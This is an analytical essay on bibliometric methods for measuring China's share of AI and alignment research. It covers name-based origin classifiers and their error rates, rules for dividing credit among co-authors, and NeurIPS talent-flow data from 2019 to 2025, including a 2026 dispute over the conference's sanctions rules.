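Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, built a similar classifier to study which AI models scientists choose. It accepts more spellings than the rule above, including Cantonese, Hokkien and Southeast Asian ones, so it looks for Chinese names from anywhere, not only the mainland. In a test on 500,000 names, its precision (the share of flagged names that were correct) was 89.8 per cent and its recall (the share of Chinese names it found) was 91.1 per cent. But the "correct" answers came from other heuristics, so these figures measure how well two automatic methods agree. Dunivin says that the classifier doesn't identify anyone's nationality, citizenship or ethnicity.

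As with ETO's classifier for safety papers, false positives reduce precision more when true cases are rare. Dunivin's figures imply that about 18 per cent of the test names had a Chinese label. If only 5 per cent did, precision would drop to about 68 per cent, and if half did, it would rise to about 98 per cent. A name rule should therefore be more precise for a machine-learning conference than for a journal with few Chinese contributors, and an error rate measured in one setting doesn't apply to another.

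General-purpose tools that try to place a name anywhere in the world do worse. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, cites an evaluation of NamSor, a commercial tool, which got the nationality wrong for 19.5 per cent of people and the continent wrong for 12.6 per cent. Inoshita also cites a review of 13 studies on classifying ethnicity by name, in which recall ranged from 67 to 95 per cent. In Inoshita's own tests, large language models did better than specially trained classifiers, and their nationality errors tended to fall within the right region. Such errors still distort a count of Chinese researchers, for example when a tool classifies a Korean author as Chinese.

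Lee is the standard example of a surname that is hard to classify. Inoshita points out that it is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, note that most voters called Lee in Florida are white or Black. The pinyin rule largely avoids the problem, because the mainland spelling is Li. Other methods drop such names. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) explains that a rule requiring 90 per cent confidence would remove everyone called Lee from an analysis. Its manual check of 300 authors found that names identified Asian authors reliably even at lower thresholds, but "Asian" also includes Indian, Japanese and Korean researchers, so the result is weak evidence that names can reliably identify Chinese ones.

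Adding up probabilities works better than dropping uncertain names. If 30 per cent of the Lees in a population are Chinese, a hundred Lees should add 30 people to the total, whereas a yes-or-no rule would add either none or a hundred. Chasalow and colleagues compared the two approaches on Florida's voter file, which records voters' self-reported race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group based on surname and neighbourhood overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points. They also show that, under common assumptions, yes-or-no labels shrink measured differences between groups. A study that sorts authors by name and compares their citations could therefore understate the gap.

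Tools that infer demographics from names can be much less accurate for some groups than their average error rate suggests. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 authors in sociology, economics and communication and compared their answers with the tools' predictions. The most popular gender-prediction tool was wrong for 4.6 per cent of authors overall, but for 43 per cent of Chinese women. Among Black scholars, race was more likely to be labelled correctly for those with a parent who held a PhD than for those whose parents hadn't gone to college, while the reverse was true among Indian scholars. If Chinese people who settle abroad for good are more likely to adopt English given names, a count of the diaspora based on pinyin names will miss a larger share of them than of recent arrivals.

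### The NeurIPS 2018 sample

Researchers can also use names to narrow down whose CVs to look up. MacroPolo did this for its main group of 3,824 authors at NeurIPS 2018. It identified 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of them at random, and looked up each one's education and current job. From this sample, it estimated that 955 authors, about a quarter of the main group, were Chinese-born. It could look up all 113 authors whose papers were chosen for talks.

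By this estimate, about 88 per cent of the authors with Chinese surnames were Chinese by education. Counting surnames alone would have given 1,087, which is 14 per cent too many. The searches were therefore worth doing, and 69 took far less work than 1,087 would have.

However, they could only remove people from the count. The other 2,737 authors had no Chinese surname and were not sampled, so the study could not find anyone from China among them. Sung-ho would be one such author, and so would a Tibetan graduate of a Beijing university or a woman from Nanjing who publishes under her English husband's surname. A second small sample, drawn from the 2,737, would have given an estimate of how many were from China.

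MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. Applying this to the 88 per cent gives between about 870 and 1,040 Chinese authors, or 23 to 27 per cent of the group, which is precise enough for most purposes. The margin is too narrow for the study's figures on where these authors work, which are based on only about 60 people. For a share near 60 per cent, the margin would be about 12 points. MacroPolo gives a margin of 22 points for its figure on how many graduates of American universities stayed in the United States, which is based on 14 people.

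The researchers also left out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because they could find nothing about their undergraduate education. This seems likely to lower the Chinese share further, because someone with a Chinese surname and a job in China very probably studied there. It also makes the diaspora look larger relative to those who stayed. The researchers suggest instead that the omission may partly offset the undercount of people who left China before university.

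The study also assigns employers to the country of their headquarters, which has a similar effect. A Chinese-born researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could be counted as part of the diaspora despite never having left Beijing.

### Profiling

One objection to sorting scientists by origin, whatever the method, is that it feeds suspicion of them. That suspicion has done harm in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang recount high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. Several Chinese engineers and researchers described customs officials confiscating and searching electronic devices belonging to them or people they knew. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

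The survey covered the government's conduct, and it doesn't show that talent statistics contributed to that conduct. But an origin count uses the same category as the profiling did. Someone who already believes that Chinese scientists are a security risk can read a large Chinese share at an American laboratory as a measure of that risk. MacroPolo, which compiled such figures, complained in 2019 of mistaken prosecutions and of political rhetoric that treated all Chinese students as spies.

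The objection applies more strongly to name-based methods than to degree-based ones. A researcher who lists her university on her website has chosen to publish it, but she has not agreed to let a program guess her birthplace from her name. Lockhart and colleagues connect such tools with a long history of officials and scientists imposing categories on people to control them. They advise researchers not to infer such traits without a good theoretical or ethical reason, and to prefer totals to labels for individuals.

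Defenders of origin counts can reply that the figures also document what immigrants contribute, which affiliation counts hide. In 2020, when the US government was considering new limits on Chinese students, MacroPolo used its data on researchers' origins to estimate the effect of the most extreme policy, sending home everyone of Chinese origin. It estimated that the United States would have lost 29 per cent of its leading AI researchers and that the number in China would have more than doubled.

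This is a good defence of totals, but it gives no reason to label particular people, and the error rates are a strong reason not to. In Dunivin's test, about as many Chinese names were missed as other names were wrongly flagged, so the total would have been within 2 per cent of the reference figure, even though one in ten flagged names was wrong. An analyst who needs to state a researcher's origin should rely on what that person or an official biography has published, and otherwise leave the question open.

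## Dividing the credit for one paper

An analyst who sorts authors by employer or by origin must also decide how to divide credit for each paper among them. This decision can change China's share as much as the choice between employer and origin. Three hypothetical alignment papers illustrate the effect.

- Paper A has four authors, all China-educated and all working at a university in Beijing.
- Paper B has five authors at a laboratory in the United States. Three of them are China-educated, including the first author.
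- Paper C has four authors. Two are China-educated and work at a Chinese university. The other two work at an American university. One of those is China-educated, and the other, who is not, is the first author.

Whole counting gives a country full credit for every paper with at least one qualifying author. Fractional counting splits one credit per paper among countries, here in proportion to their number of authors. First-author counting gives the whole credit to the first author's country.

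| Credit to China | Affiliation, whole | Affiliation, fractional | Affiliation, first author | Origin, whole | Origin, fractional | Origin, first author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Paper C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Share of the three papers | 67% | 50% | 33% | 100% | 78% | 67% |

Switching from employer to origin adds between 28 and 33 points to China's share, depending on the counting rule. Switching from first-author to whole counting adds 33 points on either basis. China's share is 67 per cent both when every participant is credited by employer and when only first authors are credited by origin, but the two counts credit China with different sets of papers.

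Paper A counts as one unit for China under every method. The methods give different results only for papers with mixed teams, so the choice of method matters more in a field where people from different countries often write together.

### Whole and fractional counting

Under whole counting, national shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. The United States also has 67 per cent of the three papers by affiliation, because Papers B and C both have authors there. NCSES, the American government's statistics office for science, says that whole counting measures participation in research and fractional counting measures contribution to it. For 2018 it credits the United States with 423,000 publications on a fractional count and 549,000, or 30 per cent more, on a whole count. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) uses fractional counts for national output and whole counts for international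 collaboration, and warns readers not to compare the two directly.

Whole counts also depend on whether the analyst credits countries or institutions. ETO's *Research Almanac* credits each country once per paper, whereas Lopushanskyy's first ICLR ranking credited each institution, so a paper by three mainland universities added three to the mainland's total. Crediting institutions therefore raises a country's total when its own institutions collaborate with each other.

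Fractional counting would not necessarily help China in ETO's data. Suppose that 2,000 of the papers in ETO's *AI safety* totals had authors in both China and the United States, and that each country received half the credit for them. Each would lose 1,000 papers, and the American total would go from 1.75 to 1.88 times China's, because the loss would take a larger share of China's smaller total. Papers written with third countries could raise or lower the ratio.

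The counting rule also affects citation averages. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue that whole counting gives an unfair bonus where joint papers attract extra citations, because it counts those papers more than once. If two countries each publish one paper alone, with 5 citations, and then publish one together, with 14, the average for the three papers is 8. Whole counting gives each country an average of 9.5, which is above the overall average, while fractional counting gives each of them 8. ETO's citation averages for American and Chinese safety papers use whole counting, so both may be inflated in this way.

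"Fractional" is ambiguous. Waltman and van Eck distinguish four versions, which give equal weight to each author, address, organisation or country. In their example, a paper has five authors, four organisations and three countries, and the third country's only link to it is one of the fifth author's two addresses. That country gets 0.10 of the paper if authors count equally, 0.20 if addresses do, 0.25 if organisations do, and 0.33 if countries do.

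Weighting by author or address is generally preferred to splitting credit equally between institutions. If nine authors work at one organisation and one at another, splitting the paper in half probably misdescribes who did the work. Lopushanskyy's second ranking, which put China and the United States almost level, split credit by institution, so Tsinghua and Stanford would get half each for a paper with nine Tsinghua authors and one from Stanford. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) weights authors instead. It warns that this doesn't settle how to count someone who has posts in two countries.

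Weighting authors has its own weakness, because an institution gets more credit if it lists more people. If the Chinese university on Paper C added two colleagues who had only commented on a draft, China's share of the paper by affiliation would rise from a half to two thirds.

### First authors and last authors

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the supervisor usually comes last. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) tested this convention on 76,749 computer science papers. It used the macros, or typing shortcuts, in the papers' source files to estimate how much each author wrote. First authors wrote the most, and the amount declined down the list. In economics, where authors usually appear in alphabetical order, they wrote roughly equal amounts. The method measures only writing, so it can easily miss a supervisor who proposed the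 project but wrote none of the text.

Some analysts therefore credit the last author. *A review of the characteristics of 108 author-level bibliometric indicators* (2014) lists this method as "noblesse oblige". *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) treats the last author as the project's leader, after checking that alphabetical lists would not distort the results. Depending on the field, 15 to 22 per cent of papers listed their authors alphabetically, but short lists often end up in that order by chance, as half of all two-author lists should. The study simulated these chance orderings and estimated that only 1.58 per cent of papers used alphabetical order deliberately.

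Suppose the director who supervised Paper B studied in America and Paper C's last author is a professor at the Chinese university. Last-author counting then credits China with two of the three papers, A and C, or 67 per cent, by both affiliation and origin. The gap between the two counts disappears, even though four of the 13 authors are diaspora researchers, because none of the four is a last author.

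Counting by position fails when authors share a position. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) found that equal-contribution notes in biomedicine mostly concern people at the start of the author list. If Paper C's first author shared first place with a colleague at the Chinese university, and the analyst split the credit between them, China's first-author share would rise from 33 to 50 per cent by affiliation and from 67 to 83 per cent by origin. Conventions also vary within fields. According to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), some teams put the first and last authors in the usual places and alphabetise everyone between them. This doesn't affect a count of first or last authors, but it undermines any rule that gives the second author more credit than the third.

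Counts of safety research depend heavily on whether a paper is credited only to its lead organisation or to every affiliated one. The LessWrong analysis *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists 42 papers led by Google DeepMind, but 107 with any DeepMind affiliation. Counted by any affiliation, OpenAI has 74 papers and Anthropic 51. According to the analysis, its software favoured non-corporate bodies such as Mila over companies when naming the leader, so the 42 may be somewhat low. Even so, DeepMind's researchers evidently join many projects that other organisations lead.

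*China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2024) identifies the leaders of nearly six million international teams across the sciences more directly, using a machine-learning model based on authors' statements of who did what. On papers with authors in both China and the United States, about 30 per cent of the leaders worked in China in 2010 and 45 per cent in 2023. A straight line through those years reaches 50 per cent in 2027 or 2028, and the forecast for AI also reaches it before 2030.

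China supplies an even larger share of the supporting authors on these papers. Giving every author equal weight therefore credits China with more of the joint work than counting only leaders does. Wu and colleagues forecast that the imbalance will last until after 2087, but a 14-year trend is weak evidence for what will happen in sixty years.

Their leaders are Chinese by workplace, but many of the leaders on the other side may be Chinese by origin. *International Scientific Collaboration of China* (2014) examined corresponding authors, who answer for a paper after publication and are often senior. On China's joint papers with English-speaking countries and Singapore, more than 45 per cent of the foreign corresponding authors had Chinese lineage. Chinese lineage is a broader test than a mainland first degree, and the data are old, but the finding suggests that decisions about whom to call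 Chinese and how to weight them matter most for joint papers.

### Mixing addresses and names

Analysts don't have to choose between employer and origin. Xie and Freeman (2018), in *Bigger Than You Thought*, give some credit for each. Their formula for one paper is

credit to country *c* = α(*A*c/*A*) + (1 − α)(*N*c/*N*).

*A*c is the number of authors with an address in country *c*, and *A* is the number of authors counted by address. An author with institutions in two countries counts as half an author in each. *N*c is the number of authors whose names suggest they come from *c*, by the surname and given-name test described earlier, and *N* is the number of authors counted by name. On an ordinary paper, *A* and *N* are equal. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the address matters. The formula gives a fractional affiliation count at α = 1 and a fractional origin count at α =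 0.

With first degrees in place of names and α = 0.5, the three papers give China:

- Paper A: 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 4/4 = 1
- Paper B: 0.5 × 0/5 + 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3
- Paper C: 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.625

The total is 1.925 out of 3, or 64 per cent, halfway between the fractional shares by affiliation (50 per cent) and by origin (78 per cent).

The meaning of α is easier to see with the letters used earlier for the groups of researchers, applied now to the authors of one paper. If *s* is the share who stayed in China or returned, *d* the diaspora share and *f* the share of foreigners working in China, the formula becomes

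credit to China = *s* + (1 − α)*d* + α*f*.

People who come from China and work there count fully for China at any α. The weight only affects how credit is split for people who have moved. At α = 0.5, a researcher from China who works in California counts half for China and half for the United States. Any credit added to China is subtracted from the United States, so the credit for each paper still adds up to one.

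Xie and Freeman argue that α should vary with the kind of work. A paper that depends on a unique facility, such as the particle collider at CERN near Geneva, deserves a higher α than one by theorists who collaborate over the internet. *Bigger Than You Thought* (Xie and Freeman, 2019), the journal version of the study, adds the opposite case of a visiting scientist who brings a technique from home, which deserves more weight on the name. Xie and Freeman also suggest that one could divide credit by who paid for the research. But they had no evidence on the right α for different papers, so they chose 0.5.

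### China's share of science in 2016

Xie and Freeman applied the formula to journal articles in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics in Scopus. For 2016, they report that China had 18.0 per cent of the articles by address and 23.3 per cent when addresses and names had equal weight. The share was 34.5 per cent when they counted every article with at least one Chinese address or one Chinese-named author.

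The 18.0 per cent looks too low. Articles with only Chinese addresses made up 17.87 per cent of the total, and another 4.7 per cent had both Chinese and foreign addresses. China's part of that second group must add far more than the remaining 0.13 points. The journal version also suggests a higher figure. When only addresses count, China's share rose by 16.0 points between 2000 and 2016, from a little over 4 per cent, which puts it at about 20 per cent. If so, giving names equal weight with addresses raised China's share by about 3 points, not 5.3.

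| China's share of Scopus articles, 2016 | Fractional | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses only | about 20% | 22.8% |
| Addresses and names | 23.3% | 34.5% |

Here the counting rule and the decision to include names matter about equally. Switching from fractional to whole counting adds about 3 percentage points if only addresses count and 11 if names count too. Including names adds about 3 points under fractional counting and nearly 12 under whole counting. The two changes together have such a large effect because about 12 per cent of all articles had a Chinese-named author but no Chinese address. Whole counting treats each of these articles as fully Chinese, although on average fewer than half the names on them were Chinese.

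The value of α hardly affects how much China's share of authorship grew. Between 2000 and 2016 the share rose by 16.0 percentage points with all the weight on addresses and by 18.8 with all of it on names. The value of α matters much more in the two most prestigious general journals, *Nature* and *Science*. About 20 per cent of the names there in 2016 were Chinese but only 8 or 9 per cent of the addresses, so China's share could be anything from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on α.

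Xie and Freeman made a separate adjustment for journals in Chinese, most of which Scopus leaves out. CNKI, a Chinese database, held about 1.6 million science articles from 2016, roughly as many as Scopus. Counting each as equal to a Scopus article would have given China 62 per cent of the world's output. Instead they set an exchange rate based on citations. Scopus articles from 2013 averaged 9.2 citations from other Scopus articles, and CNKI articles averaged 2.3 from other CNKI articles, which makes a CNKI article worth a quarter of a Scopus one. Samples of reference lists then showed that CNKI articles often cite Scopus articles but hardly ever the reverse, and this lowered the rate to a fifth. With roughly equal numbers of articles in the two databases, China's share becomes

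(0.233 + 0.20) / (1 + 0.20) = 36 per cent.

The adjustment leaves out most science in other languages. Xie and Freeman estimate that including it would lower the result by less than 3 or 4 points. The exchange rate is a bigger source of uncertainty because citations miss some uses of research, such as when a doctor in Wuhan changes a treatment after reading an article but never publishes.

These figures cover science in general rather than alignment research, and they stop at 2016, before today's language models existed. They also exclude conference papers, which is how machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. China's position has changed since then. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, reports that by 2022 China produced over 35 per cent of articles in top-tier journals, against about 25 per cent for the United States. According to NBER's *China's Rise in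 Global Research* (2026), that figure counts articles by their authors' institutions, so it leaves out the diaspora.

### Is there a right α for alignment research?

Some alignment research, like work at CERN, depends on an institution's resources. If an experiment needs the internals of a model that a company has not released, or more computing power than any university owns, researchers can do it only as the company's employees or guests. Most of the credit for such a paper should arguably go to the institution.

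Much of the field doesn't depend on a particular laboratory in this way. Of the 2,328 safety papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences in the LessWrong analysis, 657 were on interpretability, the largest group, 457 were on alignment training and 27 were on agent foundations. Agent foundations is largely mathematical theory and needs little equipment, and researchers can do a good deal of interpretability and training work on models that anyone may download. To choose α for each paper, an analyst would have to judge whether a freely available model would have worked as well. Guessed values of 0.9 for Paper B and 0.5 for Paper C would give China 56 per cent of the credit for the three papers instead of 64.

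If a paper needed both its authors and the laboratory's model, removing either would have left no paper, so even complete information could not show which mattered more. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain, gives equal shares when every contributor is indispensable. With two contributors, the researchers and the laboratory, α is 0.5. But one could just as reasonably count the model and the computers separately, which would give the laboratory two of the three shares and make α 0.67.

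The credit left for the researchers also doesn't clearly belong to the country where they earned their first degrees. A graduate of a university in Hefei may have learned everything she knows about alignment during a doctorate in California, but the formula would still give China her entire personal share.

A high α is reasonable for work that only one laboratory could have supported, but there is no good reason to pick any particular value. It is better to publish the results for both α = 1 and α = 0, here 50 and 78 per cent, so that readers can see how much the result depends on α. Anyone who needs a single figure can use α = 0.5, which at least allows comparison with Xie and Freeman's results.

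## What talent-flow data show about the gap

For machine learning as a whole, researchers have counted authors at the NeurIPS conference both by affiliation and by origin. The counts cover people, not papers, so they need no rule for dividing credit. In 2019, the number of these authors educated in China was 2.6 times the number working there. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to about 1.4.

### NeurIPS authors from 2019 to 2025

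MacroPolo began the series with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* describes the sample as random. MacroPolo recorded where each author had studied and where they worked, counting graduate students as working at their universities. Because the conference accepted about a fifth of the papers submitted, MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers. It repeated the study for NeurIPS 2022.

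City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing 2025 figures from The Economist, reports that China was where 50 per cent of the presenting researchers "began their careers", compared with 29 per cent in 2019, and that about 37 per cent of top AI researchers now work there. "Began their careers" presumably means that they took their first degrees in China, since MacroPolo's 29 per cent was the share educated there.

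| NeurIPS | China-educated | Working in China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 18 points | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 47% | 28% | 19 points | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% | 13 points | 1.4 |

With 675 people in the sample, the gap for 2019 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between 18 and 19 points could easily be chance. The drop to 13 looks more substantial, but its size depends on which figures are used for 2025. Ma and Yang's figures for the same conference, 57 and 41 per cent, give a gap of 16 points, though authors who enter their careers on OpenReview may differ from those who don't.

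The gap therefore narrowed by 3 to 6 points after 2022, and the lower figure is small enough to be partly sampling error. The fall in the ratio is much better established, since both sources for 2025 give 1.4, compared with 2.6 in 2019.

The number of Chinese researchers working abroad probably kept growing even as the gap shrank, but more slowly than NeurIPS itself. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and, according to its fact sheet, 5,290 in 2025. If the number of authors also doubled, 13 per cent of authors in 2025 is about a third more people than 19 per cent in 2022.

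### The stay share

The stay share is the share of China-educated researchers in a sample who work in China. It connects the two counts:

share working in China = (China-educated share × stay share) + others working in China.

The "others" are people with first degrees from elsewhere, the group called *f* in the earlier algebra. The equation is true by definition, so if published figures don't satisfy it, they are inconsistent with each other.

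In the 2019 sample, 29 per cent of authors were educated in China, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37 per cent of those were at Chinese institutions. China-educated authors at Chinese institutions therefore made up about 10.7 per cent of the sample. MacroPolo put the share of all authors at Chinese institutions at 10.6 per cent, so almost nobody in the sample had come to China with a foreign first degree.

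City AM reports a stay share of nearly 70 per cent for 2025. Half of that is about 35 per cent, so others working in China account for roughly 2 of the 37 percentage points. Some of these people are probably Chinese but went abroad before university.

MacroPolo's 2022 study doesn't give a stay share, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out, but it can be roughly estimated from the equation. If everyone working in China was China-educated, the share was 28/47, or 60 per cent. If others made up 2 of those 28 points, as they seem to have done in 2025, it was 26/47, or 55 per cent. The same calculation for Ma and Yang's 2025 figures gives 72 per cent at most, close to City AM's figure.

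MacroPolo published two stay shares for 2019, 37 per cent based on the institution's home country and 34 per cent based on where the researchers themselves were. The difference of about six people suggests that slightly more of the sample worked abroad for Chinese employers than worked in China for foreign ones. City AM describes the 2025 share as more than double that of 2019, which is true only if the 34 per cent figure is used.

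With the stay share, one can see why the gap hardly moved at first and then narrowed. Rearranged, the equation becomes

gap = China-educated share × (1 − stay share) − others working in China.

Between 2019 and 2022, the China-educated share of authors rose by 18 percentage points, which on its own would have widened the gap. But the share of China-educated authors working abroad fell from 63 per cent to between 40 and 45 per cent, which roughly offset that rise. After 2022, the gap shrank because the China-educated share barely rose while the proportion working abroad fell by at least another 10 points.

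Unlike the gap in percentage points, the ratio hardly depends on how many authors are China-educated. When few foreigners work in China, the ratio is close to one divided by the stay share. The ratio and the stay share are therefore better measures than the gap of whether Chinese researchers are staying at home.

The share of authors working in China more than tripled in six years, reaching 35 per cent in 2025. Over that period, the share of authors educated in China rose from 29 to 50 per cent, and the share of those China-educated authors who worked in China rose from 37 to 70 per cent. The two changes contributed about equally. The first alone would have brought the share of authors working in China to about 19 per cent, and the second alone to about 20 per cent.

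The share of today's authors who stay in China may fall as they get older. City AM reports that nearly half of the researchers in China are still in education, compared with around 30 per cent in the West. A doctoral student in Beijing counts as having stayed, but she could still take a job in California when she graduates.

### Who works at American institutions

At American institutions in the 2019 sample, 31 per cent of the authors had first degrees from the United States, 27 per cent from China, and 11 per cent each from India and Europe. By 2022 the China-educated share had reached 38 per cent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia article. MacroPolo gives the combined American and Chinese share as 75 per cent, so the US-educated share must have been about 37 per cent, roughly equal to the China-educated share.

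The United States was nonetheless attracting a smaller proportion of Chinese researchers than before. American institutions employed 59 per cent of all authors in the 2019 sample and 42 per cent in the 2022 sample. Multiplying these figures by the shares above shows who accounts for the fall.

| Authors at American institutions, as a share of all authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China-educated | 16% | 16% |
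| US-educated | 18% | 16% |
| Educated elsewhere | 25% | 11% |
| Total | 59% | 42% |

(The second column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

China-educated researchers grew from 29 to 47 per cent of the conference, while those at American institutions held steady as a share of it. The proportion of China-educated researchers who were at American institutions therefore fell from 56 to about 34 per cent. China-educated researchers became more prominent within those institutions mainly because the share of people from third countries fell from 25 to 11 per cent. The table multiplies rounded percentages from samples, so differences of a point or two mean little, but that fall is too large to be explained by rounding or sampling error.

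MacroPolo found that 42 per cent of authors worked outside the country of their first degree in 2022, down 13 points from 2019. Nearly all Indian-educated authors worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. China-educated authors working abroad made up about 18 per cent of the sample in 2019 and 19 to 21 per cent in 2022, so the overall decline came from authors educated in other countries.

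Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research. That is a little below the 38 per cent, but their share of authors needn't equal their share of the work.

### Have the researchers who went to America returned?

The samples described so far are snapshots of different people, so they can't show whether anyone moved. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 China-educated researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample and looked up where each one worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

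Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those in companies worked for seven of the largest American technology firms. Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, founded companies.

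Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising" in the Nikkei Asia article. The group lost only a little over 2 per cent of its members a year, even though the six years included long visa delays, the prosecutions described earlier, pandemic travel bans and a rapid improvement in the jobs available in China.

The stay share nearly doubled over the same period, but return migration by people already in America could not have produced that rise. Of every 100 China-educated authors in 2019, 37 were at Chinese institutions, 56 at American ones and seven elsewhere. If the 56 moved at the rate in the follow-up, five or six of them were in China by 2025. Even if no one left China in the meantime, the group's stay share would have risen only from 37 to about 43 per cent. Because the follow-up covered only 100 people, the true rate of return could have been as high as 18 per cent, but that would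 still have raised the share to only 47 per cent.

The rest of the increase must have come from newcomers, meaning people who weren't NeurIPS authors in 2019. The conference accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and the China-educated share of authors rose from 29 to 50 per cent. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, there were more than six times as many China-educated authors in 2025. Even if all the China-educated authors from 2019 had published again, they would have been less than a sixth of the 2025 group. For the overall stay share to be near 70 per cent, between 70 and 74 per cent of the newcomers must have been working in China.

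Data on students show the same pattern. MacroPolo estimated in 2020 that the number of top AI students in China would more than triple if all the Chinese students in its American sample returned home. This implies that the United States had more than two of these Chinese students for every top AI student in China. By 2025, around three fifths of the China-educated authors had continued their studies in China, according to City AM.

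Some newcomers had also been abroad. If three fifths studied in China and nearly 70 per cent now work there, about a tenth of the whole group must have returned after studying elsewhere or gone straight into work without further study, and more if some of those who studied in China later left. The follow-up misses anyone who arrived in America after 2019 and went home before 2025, and recent graduates may be readier to leave than the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin told Nikkei Asia that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them go back, which is only one person's impression but is three times the rate in the follow-up.

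Sheehan and Zhuang reach the same conclusion about newcomers, though they stress that their data on it are limited. If young researchers are choosing not to go to the United States, the diaspora will shrink only as older members retire or stop publishing, and in a growing field it may not shrink at all. It would shrink quickly if established researchers were leaving.

### Other conferences and closed laboratories

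All these samples come from one conference. When MacroPolo published its 2018 study, it warned that a fuller picture of AI talent would need other conferences, citation counts and machine-learning contests. AI World says its affiliation figures for ICLR 2026 are consistent with those for NeurIPS 2025. The China-educated share has no comparable check, because AI World counts only institutions.

China's share of AI researchers depends heavily on who is counted. City AM cites the research-data company Digital Science as saying that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. That can be consistent with a 37 per cent share at NeurIPS, because most active researchers never publish there. But MacroPolo found in 2022 that the United States was still by far the leading place of work for the top 2 per cent.

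A conference sample also misses people whose employers don't let them publish, and those at the leading American companies may differ from the authors at American universities. By The Economist's count, at most 15 per cent of the contributors to GPT-5 were China-educated, compared with 38 per cent of those at American institutions in the 2022 sample. GPT-5 is one model from one company, but its lower share is a reason not to apply the 38 per cent figure to every American laboratory.

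As a rough calculation, suppose that for every 100 authors at NeurIPS 2025, ten comparable researchers at American companies published nothing. If 15 per cent of them were China-educated, including them would lower both of China's shares by about 3 points, to 47 and 34 per cent, and leave the gap at 13 points. If 38 per cent were China-educated, the gap would grow to 15 points. Leaving out closed American laboratories therefore makes China's shares look too high, but it probably doesn't distort the gap much. Chinese companies also keep research private, which makes China's shares look too low.

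### The dispute over sanctions in 2026

A dispute in March 2026 could make the next figure in the series impossible to compare with the earlier ones. On 23 March the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference. The handbook linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned entities and indicated that these entities and their collaborators could not take part, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) lists Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected.

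Two Chinese bodies retaliated within days, as Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) reports. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do reviewing or other work for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella organisation for scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for grants to attend. It also said that NeurIPS 2026 papers would no longer count as representative achievements in applications to its programmes.

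The organisers clarified their position the same day. Some researchers outside China, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had already refused to review. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, she welcomed the clarification but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

Some of the rise in the stay share between 2019 and 2025 may reflect changes in where researchers in China publish. The retaliatory threats only make sense if Chinese researchers normally gain something from a NeurIPS paper, such as a stronger grant application. If these rewards grew over that period, more researchers in China would have sent their best work to NeurIPS instead of elsewhere, raising both China's affiliation share and the stay share even if nobody had moved. None of the talent studies measures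 this effect.

A boycott would have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the authors based in China had stayed away from the 2025 conference and everyone else had come, the China-educated share would have dropped from 50 to 46 per cent and the share working in China from 37 to 32. The gap would have widened from 13 to more than 14 points, and the stay share would have fallen from 70 to 65 per cent. An analyst could easily mistake these changes for renewed emigration by Chinese researchers.

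It is still unclear whether Chinese submissions to NeurIPS fell in 2026. The deadline for full papers was 6 May, according to NeurIPS, almost six weeks after the clarification, so researchers had time to change their minds. A similar case suggests that many would have submitted anyway. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, another large conference, in its rankings, and Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers in 2026 as a result. They submitted more than any other group, though visa problems kept many from attending. But a downgrade is milder than a call for a boycott, so the comparison is only suggestive.

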